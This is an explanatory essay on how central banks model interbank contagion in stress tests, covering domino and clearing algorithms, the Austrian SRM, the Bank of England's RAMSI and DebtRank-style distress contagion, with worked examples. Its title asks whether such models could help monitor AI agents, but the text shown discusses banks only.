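# Interbank contagion models in central bank stress tests, and whether they could guide the monitoring of AI agents

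## What a contagion module calculates

A bank stress test is a calculation of how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis, and of whether it would have enough capital left to carry on. Central banks and supervisors run such tests regularly, usually on all the large banks of a country at once. Since the mid-2000s, and more widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some of them have added a contagion module, the part of the test that calculates losses passed from one institution to another. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, describe network models of bank contagion at central banks from Canada to Peru. (The "agents" of that title are simulated banks, households and traders.)

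The same arithmetic might apply to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out sequences of actions, such as purchases or trades, with limited human approval. That depends on what inputs the calculation needs and how reliable its results are, and both are easiest to see with banks.

### From scenario to pass mark

Supervisors begin with a scenario, such as a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third. The scenario should be severe but plausible, according to *Stress testing*, a guide from Austria's central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank (OeNB). Analysts then estimate how many of a bank's borrowers would default, how much of each loan it would recover, and what it would lose on its other business. They subtract the total loss from the bank's capital, the shareholders' money and retained profits that absorb losses before depositors and other creditors do.

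Stress tests usually judge a bank by its capital ratio, which is its loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Riskier loans count for more in the risk-weighted total. Most tests today use the CET1 ratio, which counts only the most dependable kind of capital, chiefly common shares and retained profits. A bank with capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a ratio of 12%. If it loses 5 in the scenario and its risk-weighted assets don't change, the ratio falls to 7%, and the bank passes if the authority has set the pass mark at 6%.

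In a bottom-up stress test, each bank runs the scenario on its own books and reports the result, while in a top-down test the authority runs one model for all banks. Hoggarth, Logan and Zicchino describe the trade-off in *Macro stress tests of UK banks*, drawing on their experience at the Bank of England. Banks know their own loans in far more detail than the authority does, but their methods differ, so their results are hard to compare, and the authority cannot ask for them very often.

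The Bank of England tried both in 2002, for the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) periodic review of the UK financial system under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). In the harshest of four scenarios, share prices fell by 35% in Britain and worldwide. The major UK-owned banks estimated their own losses at £432 million on average, about 5% of their core capital. Using its top-down equation, the Bank estimated that four of these banks would increase the money they set aside for bad loans by an average of £172 million in the first year, or 1.6% of core capital. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the banks also counted losses on trading and other business.

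Both figures are first-round losses, meaning what an institution loses directly from the scenario. A second-round loss is what it loses because other institutions failed, weakened or reacted. Hoggarth and colleagues drew the full test as a chain of six boxes, running from the scenario through borrowers' defaults and each bank's losses to a threshold for failure, and ending with "second-round impact on other banks". Their 2002 exercise did not include that last step, which they listed as future work. They also said that their analysis ignored how banks and their creditors would react to a weakened bank.

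A test of each bank alone cannot fill the gap, however careful it is. A bank knows what it has lent to another bank, but not what the same scenario would do to that bank's loans or whom that bank has lent to in turn, so it treats the other bank as one more borrower with a good credit rating. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2002) studied the system as a whole because mutual debts can hide a bank's true risk from anyone who looks at banks one by one.

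Interbank loans are often large relative to the lender's equity. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011), a survey of more than 15 studies, reports that at the end of 2006 the median bank's lending to other banks exceeded its equity in five of eight developed countries. Many European banks had lent other banks at least five times their equity.

### The domino algorithm

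An exposure is the amount one institution stands to lose if another does not pay. An exposure matrix is a table of who owes how much to whom. Here is one for four invented banks. Each row lists one lender's claims on the other banks, followed by its capital.

| Lender | Claim on A | Claim on B | Claim on C | Claim on D | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | (fails at the start) |
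| B | 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | – | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 | – | 7 |

The module also needs the loss given default, the share of an exposure that the creditor loses when the debtor fails. With these numbers in hand, most of the studies in Upper's survey follow a procedure that the economist Craig Furfine introduced in a study of overnight lending between American banks:

1. Assume that one bank fails.
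2. Charge each of its creditors the exposure times the loss given default.
3. Count as failed any bank whose total loss has reached its capital.
4. Charge the creditors of the newly failed banks in the same way, on top of what they have already lost, and repeat until a round brings no new failure.

Suppose bank A fails and the loss given default is 60%. B loses 60% of its claim of 8 on A, which is 4.8, and survives with 0.2 of capital. C loses 60% of its claim of 2, which is 1.2. D has no claim on A. No other bank fails, and the second-round losses come to 6.

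Now put the loss given default at 62.5%. B loses exactly 5 and fails. C has claims of 2 on A and 6 on B, both now failed, so it loses 62.5% of 8, again 5, and fails too. D loses 62.5% of its claim of 5 on C, a little over 3, and survives on its capital of 7. Second-round losses have more than doubled, to about 13, and two more banks are gone, all because one input moved by two and a half percentage points. (Upper's version of the rule has a bank fail only when the loss exceeds its capital. With that rule the cascade starts a hair above 62.5%.)

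This is domino contagion, in which a bank passes on losses only when it fails outright. At 60%, B has almost no capital left, yet the algorithm still values C's claim of 6 on B in full. Later models allow for distress contagion, in which claims on a weakened bank lose value before it fails. Others also include lenders withdrawing funding and prices falling after forced asset sales.

Because computers do the calculations, most researchers let each bank fail in turn and try a wide range of values for the loss given default. They can then rank the banks by the results. The OeNB's *Financial Stability Report 24* distinguishes a bank's contagiousness (the share of the system's assets in the banks it brings down) from its vulnerability (the number of banks whose failure would bring it down). In the example, with a loss given default of 62.5%, A is the only contagious bank. B and C are each vulnerable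 to one bank, and D to none.

Results on real data differ considerably by country. In the worst cases in Upper's survey for Belgium, Italy and the United Kingdom, the banks that failed after the first one held 16% to 20% of the system's assets, while studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little contagion. For Germany the worst case was about three quarters of the system. It fell to 15% when the researchers included the guarantees that covered many German banks at the time, and to under 10% in a separate run that let banks offset their debts to one another. Because the results are so sensitive to legal arrangements, the headline figure for any one country deserves some suspicion.

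### One poorly known number

The loss given default is a problematic input because nobody knows its value. *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2007), an earlier version of the survey, collects the available evidence. American banks that failed in the mid-1980s lost on average 30% of the book value of their assets, plus 10% in administrative and legal costs. By one estimate, creditors of Continental Illinois, a large bank that the US authorities rescued, would have lost 5% if it had been allowed to fail. Creditors of BCCI, an international bank that collapsed in a fraud, expected to lose nearly everything and eventually recovered about half. The creditor banks of Herstatt, a German bank that failed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their claims by 1999.

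The Herstatt case shows that the timing of recoveries matters. A creditor that will recover 72% over 25 years has recovered almost nothing in the week of the failure, when its own survival is at stake. The loss rate a module should use may therefore be much higher than the eventual loss rate, but nobody can say how much higher.

One response is to calculate loss given default within the model. Clearing models, which build on a method that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001, solve for all payments between banks at once, because what each bank can pay depends on what its own debtors pay. In the solution, every bank either pays its debts in full or hands over everything it has, shared among its creditors in proportion to their claims. Eisenberg and Noe showed that there is only one such solution. Each failed bank then gets its own loss given default, and a later failure reduces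 what creditors recover from banks that failed earlier, an effect the domino algorithm ignores. The modeller can also add failure costs, such as legal fees or the discount on assets sold in a hurry. Upper notes that in Austrian simulations, failure costs below 10% made almost no difference, while higher costs made contagion much more frequent and more severe. The results can therefore still change sharply at a threshold, now in failure costs, and the modeller must also make assumptions about collateral and which creditors are paid first.

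First-round losses also shift the threshold for a cascade. In the four-bank example with a loss given default of 60%, A's failure brought down no other bank. But if a recession first costs B and C 0.2 each, both have capital of 4.8. When A fails, B loses 4.8 and fails, and C, with claims of 8 on A and B together, also loses 4.8 and fails. A loss too small to threaten either bank by itself has made the cascade possible. This is the main reason for putting a contagion module inside a stress test instead of running it alone. Using real data on Austrian banks, *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013) similarly argues that lending between banks may not set off a system-wide cascade by itself, but in some conditions it amplifies the damage from a common exposure, in this case assets that many banks hold at once.

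Upper's sharpest criticism is that in both methods the simulated banks do nothing while their debtors get into trouble. Real banks cut credit lines and refuse to renew loans, which protects them but may cause the weak bank to fail. The cost of insuring Lehman Brothers' debt had been climbing for months before the American investment bank failed in September 2008. No major institution failed because of direct losses on Lehman, and Upper doubts that a state-of-the-art simulation would have predicted the shocks that followed.

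### Where the exposures come from

Normally only the two banks involved know the size of a loan between them, so the best source of data is compulsory reporting, either to the supervisor or to a credit register, a public database of loans. Italy, Hungary and Mexico had fairly complete reports by the time of Upper's survey. Elsewhere the reports omitted loans below a threshold (€1.5 million in Germany), all but the largest exposures, or derivatives, which matter most for the biggest banks. Researchers have also reconstructed overnight loans from payment records by searching for round sums that one bank sends to another and gets back the next day with interest. This method gives a new matrix for every trading day, but it detects a loan only after the borrower has repaid it.

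Where nobody collects data on bilateral exposures, analysts estimate them from balance sheets, which give each bank's total lending to and total borrowing from other banks. These totals are too few to determine every exposure. Ten banks, for example, have 90 possible exposures to one another but only 20 totals. The standard method, maximum entropy, assumes that every bank spreads its lending as evenly as the totals permit.

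Suppose the authority in the four-bank example knows only that A owes 10 in total, B 6 and C 5, and that B and C have each lent 8 and D 5. Spreading the loans evenly gives B a claim on A of about 4.4, when the true figure is 8. It also gives C a claim on A of 3.9 and D, which never lent to A, a claim of 1.7. If A fails in this estimated network, no other bank does, even at a loss given default of 100%, because the estimate has shrunk the one large exposure that the cascade depended on.

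The bias can also run the other way. Spreading exposures evenly makes a first knock-on failure less likely, but it also connects every bank to every other, so a cascade that does start can travel further. This fits Italian data, where the estimated matrix gave less contagion than the actual exposures when the loss given default was low and more when it was high. In a Dutch comparison, the estimates gave too little contagion throughout. An authority that relies on estimates cannot simply add a safety margin, because it does not know whether they overstate or understate contagion.

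### The Austrian forerunner

The OeNB was among the first central banks to put all these pieces into one working tool. Michael Boss, Gerald Krenn, Claus Puhr and Martin Summer presented this tool, the Systemic Risk Monitor (SRM), in the OeNB's *Financial Stability Report 11* (2006). It combined the reports that banks file with their supervisors and the country's register of large loans. The OeNB used it to assess risk in the whole Austrian banking system each quarter and to run regular stress tests. The model covered losses on loans and market investments together, and according to *Stress tests*, an older page on the OeNB's website, analysts could also use it to quantify contagion between banks.

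The best published figures on how much contagion such a model produces for Austria come from the 2006 version of Elsinger, Lehar and Summer's *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*. The three drew thousands of random combinations of market and credit losses, applied them to every Austrian bank, and then ran a clearing model on the loans between the banks. This let them separate direct failures, caused by the losses themselves, from contagious ones, which happened because another bank did not pay. They had to estimate part of the exposure matrix, and the debts that banks reported owing one another came to only 96% of the claims.

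Contagion was rare. If failed banks paid nothing on their interbank debts, at least one contagious failure occurred in 0.863% of the scenarios over a one-quarter horizon. If creditors shared whatever the failed banks had left, with no failure costs, the figure was 0.045%. When Elsinger and colleagues ignored what they knew of the network's structure and estimated all exposures from totals, the two figures rose to 2.02% and 0.92%. The second figure rose twentyfold, a change in the opposite direction from the one in the four-bank example.

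The share of failures due to contagion varied even more than these shares of scenarios, depending on what creditors were assumed to recover. Under the pay-nothing assumption, the median bank's chance of failing within the quarter was 0.54%, and the median chance of failing through contagion was also 0.54%, so nearly all of a typical bank's risk came from other banks. These figures also imply that contagion was rare but usually reached the typical bank when it occurred. With no failure costs, the chance of failing through contagion rounded to zero for at least nine banks in ten, so contagion accounted for almost none of a typical bank's risk.

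The conditions under which contagion broke out varied less. In a variant where large market losses and large loan losses coincided, and failed banks again paid nothing, contagion followed in about one in a thousand scenarios where five or fewer banks failed directly, and in more than four out of five where 21 to 50 did. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* accordingly says in its abstract that the main source of systemic risk is that banks hold similar asset portfolios, a common exposure, and ranks this ahead of contagion.

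## RAMSI, the Bank of England's first system-wide model

The Austrian SRM had a horizon of only one quarter, but recessions usually take longer than that to produce bad loans. Researchers at the Bank of England, working with Claus Puhr of the OeNB, extended the approach to three years and added losses that spread through asset prices and, a little later, through funding. They called the result the Risk Assessment Model of Systemic Institutions (RAMSI). *Towards a Framework for Quantifying Systemic Stability* (Alessandri, Gai and colleagues, 2009) presented the prototype, which covered ten major UK banks. *Funding Liquidity Risk in a Quantitative Model of Systemic Stability* (Aikman, Alessandri and colleagues, 2009) added funding crises and described RAMSI as one of the largest analytical projects in the Bank's history. *RAMSI* (Burrows, Learmonth and McKeown, 2012) described the version that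 the Bank had by then used in a real stress test.

### One quarter in the model

RAMSI runs one quarter at a time. Each quarter starts with values for economic and financial variables (26 in the 2012 version), such as GDP, unemployment, property prices and interest rates. The user can fix the variables' paths in advance, as in an ordinary stress test, or let a statistical model generate them from past relationships among the variables.

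Equations then turn these variables into each bank's income, which consists of interest earned less interest paid, trading income and fees, minus operating expenses and losses on loans. For British companies, Burrows and colleagues give the share of loans that banks write off as:

−0.49 + 1.21 × (probability of default two quarters earlier) − 0.80 × (proportional change in commercial property prices over two years)

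A fall in property prices raises losses directly. The default probability depends partly on GDP growth one and two years earlier. Each bank's loss rate rises and falls with the national rate, but around the bank's own historical average, so a bank that lost less than its rivals in the past also loses less in the scenario.

Profit left after tax and dividends adds to the bank's capital, while a loss reduces it. The model then calculates the new capital ratio. A weaker bank has to pay more for its funding. To calculate how much more, Aikman and colleagues used data on 293 banks in 33 countries to estimate an equation that converts profits, costs and similar figures into a credit rating, and they assigned an interest rate to each rating. A downgrade raises a bank's funding costs and so lowers its later profits, which may lead to another downgrade.

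Past a set threshold, investors refuse to lend to the bank at all, and it fails. It can also fail because its capital ratio falls too low, which was the only cause of failure in the prototype. Other banks then lose part of what they had lent to it. Their own securities lose value as the failed bank's holdings are sold off in large amounts, and investors become warier of any bank that resembles it. If these losses push another bank over a threshold, the model repeats these steps until no more banks fail.

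Finally, the surviving banks reinvest their earnings. In the 2012 version, each bank has a target capital ratio. A bank below its target puts its earnings into assets with a risk weight of zero, which raises the ratio. A bank above its target expands, keeping its initial asset mix, until the ratio falls to the target. A bank that made a loss shrinks. The next quarter begins from the new balance sheets.

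### What a failure costs the other banks

In the prototype, a bank fails when its Tier 1 capital (a slightly broader measure than CET1) drops below 4% of its risk-weighted assets, the regulatory minimum at the time. It usually still has some capital then, so on paper it could repay everyone. Alessandri and colleagues therefore charge it a failure cost of 10% of its remaining assets, to cover lawyers, accountants, redundancies and the damage to its relationships with borrowers. The 10% figure comes from research on American bank failures.

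The losses passed to other banks depend heavily on this failure cost. An invented bank with assets of 100, risk-weighted assets of 50 and capital of 1.9 has a capital ratio of 3.8% and owes 98.1. If it fails, the failure cost cuts its assets to 90, leaving its creditors 8.1 short. In the prototype, other banks rank behind the rest of the failed bank's creditors, so if they have lent it 20, they bear the whole shortfall and lose about 40% of their money. Without the failure cost, they would have lost nothing. RAMSI calculates loss given default using Eisenberg and Noe's clearing method, so the poorly known input is now the failure cost, and its value of 10% is close to the threshold in the Austrian simulations.

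The exposure matrix covers the ten banks, some smaller British institutions and some large international ones. Only the ten can fail because of the economic scenario, but the others can pass on losses. British banks had to report their large exposures, and the modellers used these reports where they had them. They filled the gaps by maximum entropy, capping each estimated exposure at the reporting threshold because a bank would have had to report anything larger. This method preserves the large exposures that pure maximum entropy would shrink. The matrix stays the same for all three years, while everything else on the balance sheets changes.

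For fire sales, meaning forced sales at depressed prices, the prototype treats all trading assets as one asset with a normal price of 1. When failed banks sell a fraction *x* of all such assets in the market, the price falls to

*q* = e<sup>−0.81*x*</sup>

The modellers assumed that British banks together hold a tenth of the market. If they all had to sell everything, *x* would be 0.1 and the price would fall by about 8%. After a sale, every surviving bank writes down its own holdings to the lower price, but only for that quarter, because the price then returns to 1. Alessandri and colleagues conceded that a slower recovery would fit the crisis better and would cost the banks more.

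In the follow-up paper, Aikman and colleagues treated equities, corporate bonds and securities backed by mortgages or other loans separately. They set the market depth so that prices fall by 2%, 4% and 5% respectively when the bank with the largest holding sells all of it. There was little evidence for these numbers. The closest match was an episode in 2005 when hedge funds sold about 5% of all American convertible bonds, at a discount of at most 2.7%. Aikman and colleagues acknowledged that studies of such episodes did not allow a precise calibration and that they had also relied on their own judgement of what was plausible.

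### Losses with two peaks

Alessandri and colleagues ran the prototype on balance sheets from the end of 2005, with 1,000 random economic paths over three years. In a first run, they left out trading gains and losses. Banks made a profit on every path, including those with recessions, and none failed.

They next made trading assets sensitive to the markets, so that a 12% fall in share prices relative to trend, or a rise of two percentage points in interest rates, cut the value of net trading assets by 2.5%. They chose these numbers so that some banks would fail and activate the contagion module. On 18 of the 1,000 paths, at least one bank failed because of the economic shock itself. When the model included both interbank losses and fire sales, at least three banks failed on every one of those paths. When it included only one of the two channels, two contagious failures occurred less than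 half the time.

The resulting distribution of the banking system's total assets has two peaks, a large one for a healthy system and a much smaller one far out in the tail, even though the economic shocks follow a bell curve. Very bad outcomes are therefore more likely than moderately bad ones. The second peak appears because a bank that fails, even narrowly, loses a tenth of its assets at once and often causes other banks to fail, while a bank that narrowly survives adds no such losses.

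The 18 paths out of 1,000 are not an estimate of how often banks fail, because the modellers adjusted the trading losses until failures appeared. The finding that the two channels amplify each other is more useful, although it also depends on the 10% failure cost. In another illustration, Alessandri and colleagues combined a fall in share prices, higher default rates, more expensive interbank borrowing and a less liquid market, where selling a tenth of all trading assets lowered the price by 12%. On some paths, as many as six of the ten banks failed. In 2012 Bank staff described all the results in these early papers as purely illustrative, and the researchers had presented them the same way at the time.

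### Points on the way to a funding crisis

Banks often run out of funding well before they run out of capital. A model that only raises their interest rates would miss this, since lenders may withdraw suddenly and at quite different levels of cost. Aikman and colleagues built a separate scoring system, called the "danger zone" approach, in which each bank collects points on eight indicators. At 25 points a bank can no longer raise long-term unsecured funding, and at 35 it loses short-term unsecured funding as well. In their simulations, they ignored the lower threshold and let a bank fail at 35.

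One indicator, the capital ratio, measures solvency. Two measure liquidity, based on how much the bank relies on market funding and how soon it has to repay it. The remaining five concern confidence: unexpected losses, resemblance to a bank already in trouble, the premium on lending between banks, falls in share prices and weak GDP. The three areas carry roughly equal weight, and a bank can reach the threshold through an extreme score in one or moderate scores in several. Burrows and colleagues explain that the model bases the resemblance penalty on past correlations between banks' share prices, assuming that investors will pull their money out of every bank whose shares have tended to move with those of the troubled one.

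Aikman and colleagues acknowledged that the weights are a matter of judgement. They chose them with the help of historical cases, including Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. As an example, they scored Continental Illinois, which crosses 25 points in mid-1982, when it lost its longer-term domestic funding, and 35 points in May 1984, when lenders around the world stopped funding it. The fit is good, but because historical cases had guided the weights, it is weaker evidence than a good fit to a case the modellers had not looked at beforehand.

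They then ran 500 paths on balance sheets from the end of 2007. The distribution again had a second, smaller peak in the tail. The banks that failed still had capital ratios well above 4%, and it was the loss of funding that brought them down. The scores below come from one path on which three banks failed in turn. (Three indicators on which all of them scored zero are left out.)

| Indicator | Bank 1 | Bank 2, at first | Bank 2, after one failure | Bank 3, at first | Bank 3, after one failure | Bank 3, after two failures |
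|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | 20.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Short-term funding | 2 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reliance on market funding | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Resemblance to a troubled bank | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Premium on interbank lending | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **41.5** | **26.5** | **35.5** | **26** | **33** | **38** |

Bank 2 fails only because it resembles Bank 1. Its capital score is zero before and after. Bank 3 loses money on its loans to Bank 2 and on the fire sale, and Aikman and colleagues present these losses as important. But the losses add only 2 points to Bank 3's score, which would have reached 36 without them, and Bank 3 would still have failed. The exposure matrix therefore makes no difference to which banks fail on this path.

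The outcome is also very sensitive to the weights, whose scale the modellers set by judgement. If the resemblance penalty for Bank 2 had been 8 points instead of 9, Bank 2 would have stopped at 34.5 and survived, Bank 3 would have stayed at 33, and one bank would have failed instead of three.

In 2012 Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues developed the funding side further in *Liquidity risk, cash-flow constraints and systemic feedbacks*. In their model, a bank that loses its long-term funding has to rely more and more on short-term loans, which further undermines confidence in it.

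### The test of 2011

Aikman and colleagues expected the Bank to use RAMSI to rank banks by vulnerability, test new capital rules and assess how much the recent capital injections had made the system safer. Bank staff later documented in detail how RAMSI was used in the IMF's 2011 FSAP for the United Kingdom. That exercise covered the five largest providers of banking services to the British economy (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander), using balance sheets from the end of 2010.

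The IMF set a baseline and three adverse scenarios. Burrows and colleagues report results for the "severe double-dip", in which the British economy shrinks by 0.2% in 2011 and 2.6% in 2012 and then grows by 0.2% in 2013, while property and share prices fall sharply. In the baseline, the economy grows by about 2% in each of those years. In the double-dip, the banks' combined profits over the five years to 2015 were about £115 billion, or 60%, below the baseline. In the first year they made a small loss overall, comparable to the one in 2008.

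Extra losses on loans accounted for about £50 billion of the shortfall. They built up slowly and peaked in 2014. Trading income was £45 billion lower over the first three years. Net interest income fell by more than £20 billion in the first two years, mainly because funding became more expensive. Write-downs on government and bank debt added more than £20 billion to the shortfall.

Much of this came from outside RAMSI's own equations. In tests, the model could not produce a rise in funding costs as large as the one in the crisis, perhaps because the ratings equation of 2009 rested on data from 1999 to 2006. Staff therefore added between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points by hand, with the largest increases for the weakest banks. The trading equation had failed badly on the crisis years, so they followed an IMF guideline instead. The IMF also prescribed the write-downs. For loans outside Britain,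 the Bank generally replaced the model's forecasts with separate estimates and judgement.

The contagion module did not affect the result of RAMSI's best-documented test. No bank's capital fell far enough to trigger the crisis effects, so no bank lost access to funding, sold assets in a fire sale or defaulted on another bank. Although the Bank had built the model to capture second-round losses, the test estimated only first-round losses and the banks' own higher funding costs.

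The absence of contagion could be good news about British banks, which had raised a lot of capital since 2008, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a weakened bank could do to others. Burrows and colleagues concluded that the system would have withstood the scenario, though they stressed how uncertain the results were. Direct losses between banks in RAMSI follow the domino pattern, which they named as a weakness. They wrote that the feedback effects will often not occur unless the scenario is severe enough and some bank starts out weak, and they hoped to make contagion set in by stages. In the 2011 test, the nearest thing to distress contagion was the write-down on bank debt, whose size the IMF had fixed in advance.

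The five banks also ran the scenario on their own models, overseen by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's banking supervisor. RAMSI gave higher baseline capital ratios than these bottom-up tests, probably because banks in RAMSI kept their risk-weighted assets constant until they reached their capital targets, while in the banks' own tests these assets grew in line with the economy. The scenario reduced capital ratios by similar amounts relative to each method's baseline, slightly more in RAMSI. Burrows and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring but could not rule out chance. Some of the agreement must also come from the common instructions, since both methods used the IMF's scenario and its guideline on trading income. The comparison could not check the contagion module, which had contributed nothing to the figures.

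### Banks that follow rules

Banks in RAMSI follow fixed rules for dividends, reinvestment and capital targets rather than planning ahead. In the main alternative, which many macroeconomists prefer, each bank chooses the lending and funding it expects to give the best result. Such a model is very hard to solve with realistic balance sheets, and the 2009 version of RAMSI had about 650 balance-sheet items.

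The rules also make the results easy to explain. If a bank fails in RAMSI, an analyst can trace the failure back through the funding score and the loan losses to a particular fall in GDP or house prices. Aikman and colleagues valued this "story-telling" capacity so highly that they hesitated to add sources of randomness beyond the economic path. More randomness would have made the range of outcomes more realistic, but two identical recessions could then have ended differently, which would have been harder to explain. Their choice seems reasonable for a central bank that has to justify its concerns to banks and the public.

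The drawback is that the model's banks are passive when they are under stress. In the 2009 version, a bank that loses money cannot sell assets, reduce its lending or raise capital, so it borrows more to fill the gap. This probably makes the bank look more fragile than it is. But it may also make the rest of the system look safer, because a real bank that cuts its lending and sells securities to save itself harms borrowers and other banks. Even in the 2012 version, fire sales happen only after a bank has failed, and the banks' troubles do not feed back into the economy. The equations may also break down under extreme stress, as Burrows and colleagues warned, since they describe how income moved with the economy in the past.

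The authorities are passive too, apart from changing interest rates. The modellers left out rescues partly because these are hard to predict, and partly to give policymakers a baseline to compare an intervention with.

### After 2012

Burrows and colleagues still had plans for RAMSI, including better feedback effects and links from the banks back to the economy. In the Bank's regular stress tests, however, the banks calculated the effects of the scenario with their own models, and Bank staff then challenged and adjusted the figures. According to *Four Years of Concurrent Stress Testing at the Bank of England*, by Churm and Nahai-Williamson, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for the stability of the system as a whole, recommended regular tests in 2013, and the first followed in 2014.

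RAMSI still existed in some form two years later. The IMF's *The Bank of England's Stress Testing Framework* (2016) lists it as a notable example of the "system" models in the Bank's research and development programme. It calls RAMSI "potentially well suited" to system-level tests, which suggests that the Bank was not yet using it that way. The IMF also advised the Bank to invest faster in its models, but its top priority was the detailed models of loan losses and particular sectors that the Bank used to check the banks' own figures, with models of contagion a lower priority.

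It is not clear when, or whether, the Bank of England formally retired RAMSI. Part of the idea returned in 2025, when the Bank introduced an approach that uses its own estimates of a scenario's effects alongside those of the banks. By then it had built a separate and much narrower model of losses between banks, in which a bank can harm its creditors without failing.

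## The Bank of England's solvency contagion model

Bank of England staff set out their plans for the annual tests in *A framework for stress testing the UK banking system* (2013). They promised to get better over time at capturing feedback between individual banks and between banks and the economy. They wrote that ignoring this feedback could make the system look much more resilient than it was.

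They listed four ways one bank's troubles can hurt another, which were interbank exposures, fire sales, cash hoarding and loss of confidence. They wrote that claims on a bank fall in value if it "suffers losses or defaults", so they already had distress contagion in mind, whereas in RAMSI a bank had to fail before it caused direct losses to others. The Bank would do this modelling itself, because the effects arise between banks. Until the tools were ready, staff would rely on judgement, scenario design and checking the banks' plans against one another. For example, if several banks planned to sell similar assets, staff might assume a lower price.

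The first new tool covered only exposures between banks. *The decline of solvency contagion risk* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017) presented a model in which creditors mark down their claims on a bank as its chance of failure rises. A journal version, *Forward-looking solvency contagion*, appeared in 2019.

### Passing on losses before a failure

DebtRank, the simplest method for modelling distress contagion, passes on losses in proportion to the capital a bank has lost. *Leveraging the network* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2015) argues that domino models are inadequate. Regulators want banks to keep their largest single exposure well below their capital, so in most domino simulations one failure never causes another and every bank appears harmless. But a bank that has lost half its capital is less likely to repay its debts, and claims on it are worth less in the market.

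DebtRank gives each bank a distress level *h*, the share of its initial capital that it has lost:

*h* = (initial capital − current capital) / initial capital

A bank's distress level, *h*, runs from 0 if it is unharmed to 1 if it has failed. The creditor's loss on a claim is the exposure times the loss given default times the debtor's *h*.

In the four-bank example, with a loss given default of 60%, B still loses 4.8 when A fails, which is 96% of its capital. C loses 1.2 on A and now also loses 3.46 on B, which is 60% of 96% of its claim of 6. These losses use up 93% of C's capital, so D loses 2.79 on its claim of 5 on C. Second-round losses total about 12.2, compared with 6.0 under domino rules, although only A fails in either case.

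The proportional rule also removes the sudden jump in losses. Raising the loss given default to 62.5%, which more than doubled losses under the domino rules, increases them only from 12.2 to 13.1 under the proportional rule. An error of a few percentage points in the loss given default, which is poorly known, therefore changes the estimated losses much less.

The rule's weakness is that it treats all capital losses alike. A strong bank that loses a tenth of its capital is still very likely to repay, while a bank that loses its last tenth fails, but DebtRank assigns creditors the same loss in both cases. It therefore probably overstates contagion from mild shocks. Battiston and colleagues ran it on 183 listed European banks for 2008–2013 and found that losses from interbank claims and fire sales together exceeded the first-round losses. That result depends on the proportional rule and on exposures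 they had to estimate from each bank's totals.

### Pricing the chance of default

The Bank's model replaces the straight line with a curve. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, explain that the value of a claim depends on the debtor's probability of default and a fixed recovery rate. In the terms used here:

value of claim = amount owed × (1 − loss given default × probability of default)

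The probability comes from an adapted version of a credit model that Fischer Black and John Cox published in 1976. The value of a bank's assets moves at random, and the bank defaults as soon as its capital reaches zero. According to Bardoscia's lecture slides *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2019), the horizon is one year and the researchers estimated the size of the random movements from share prices. "Capital" here can mean either all shareholders' equity or only the CET1 capital above the regulatory minimum. The narrower measure is more realistic because the authorities may step in once a bank falls below the minimum.

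The calculation then runs in a loop:

1. The scenario reduces each bank's capital.
2. The model calculates each bank's new probability of default.
3. Creditors mark down their claims on the weakened banks, which reduces their own capital.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the values stop changing.

A simplified version shows how the curve works. Suppose that A, B and C each start with capital of 5, and that over a year the value of each bank's assets follows a random path with no upward or downward trend and a standard deviation of 2. The chance that a bank's capital hits zero at some point in the year is

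probability of default = 2 × Φ(−capital / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a bank with its full capital of 5, the chance is 1.2%. It is 2.4% after the bank has lost a tenth of its capital, 21% after it has lost half and 80% after it has lost nine tenths. The table compares the second-round losses under the three rules, with a loss given default of 60%.

| Rule | A fails | A loses half its capital |
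|---|---|---|
| Domino | 6.0 | 0 |
| Proportional (DebtRank) | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Probability of default (simplified) | 11.3 | 1.3 |

When A fails, the curve gives nearly the same figure as DebtRank, because B and C end up so weak that their creditors write off most of what they can lose. When A is only weakened, the curve gives about a fifth of the DebtRank figure. A well-capitalised system can therefore absorb quite a large shock before contagion becomes noticeable. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson simulated 100 identical banks with CET1 ratios of 13.3% and found negligible contagion when every bank lost up to 20% of its capital above the minimum. They had to remove half of that capital to produce enough contagion to study.

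### The fall in contagion after 2008

Bardoscia and colleagues applied the model to what seven British banks actually owed one another between 2008 and 2015. The Bank's annual test covered the same seven: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, Royal Bank of Scotland, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. The exposures included loans, holdings of other banks' debt, and derivatives (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2017, on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank staff).

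A simplified stress test removed the same share of capital from every bank, for example half, and assumed that creditors would recover nothing from a bank that defaulted. With 2008 data, contagion losses could be as large as the initial shock. According to Bardoscia's slides, losses on a bank's direct claims could be about as large as the losses that reached it through longer chains. By the end of the period, contagion losses had become negligible.

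To find out why, the researchers built artificial balance sheets. They took the banks as they stood at one date, replaced only their exposures with those of a later date, and ran the model again. They then did the same with capital alone, and repeated both tests in the opposite direction as a check. More capital and smaller exposures together explained almost all of the fall, but their relative contributions varied from year to year.

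In 2009–2010 and 2011–2012, changes in banks' capital increased contagion losses even though total capital rose or stayed roughly level. Bardoscia and colleagues attribute this to the way capital and exposures shifted among the banks. Extra capital does little for the system if it goes to a bank that owes the others almost nothing while a bank that owes them a lot grows weaker. A supervisor who looked only at total capital would have thought the system was getting safer.

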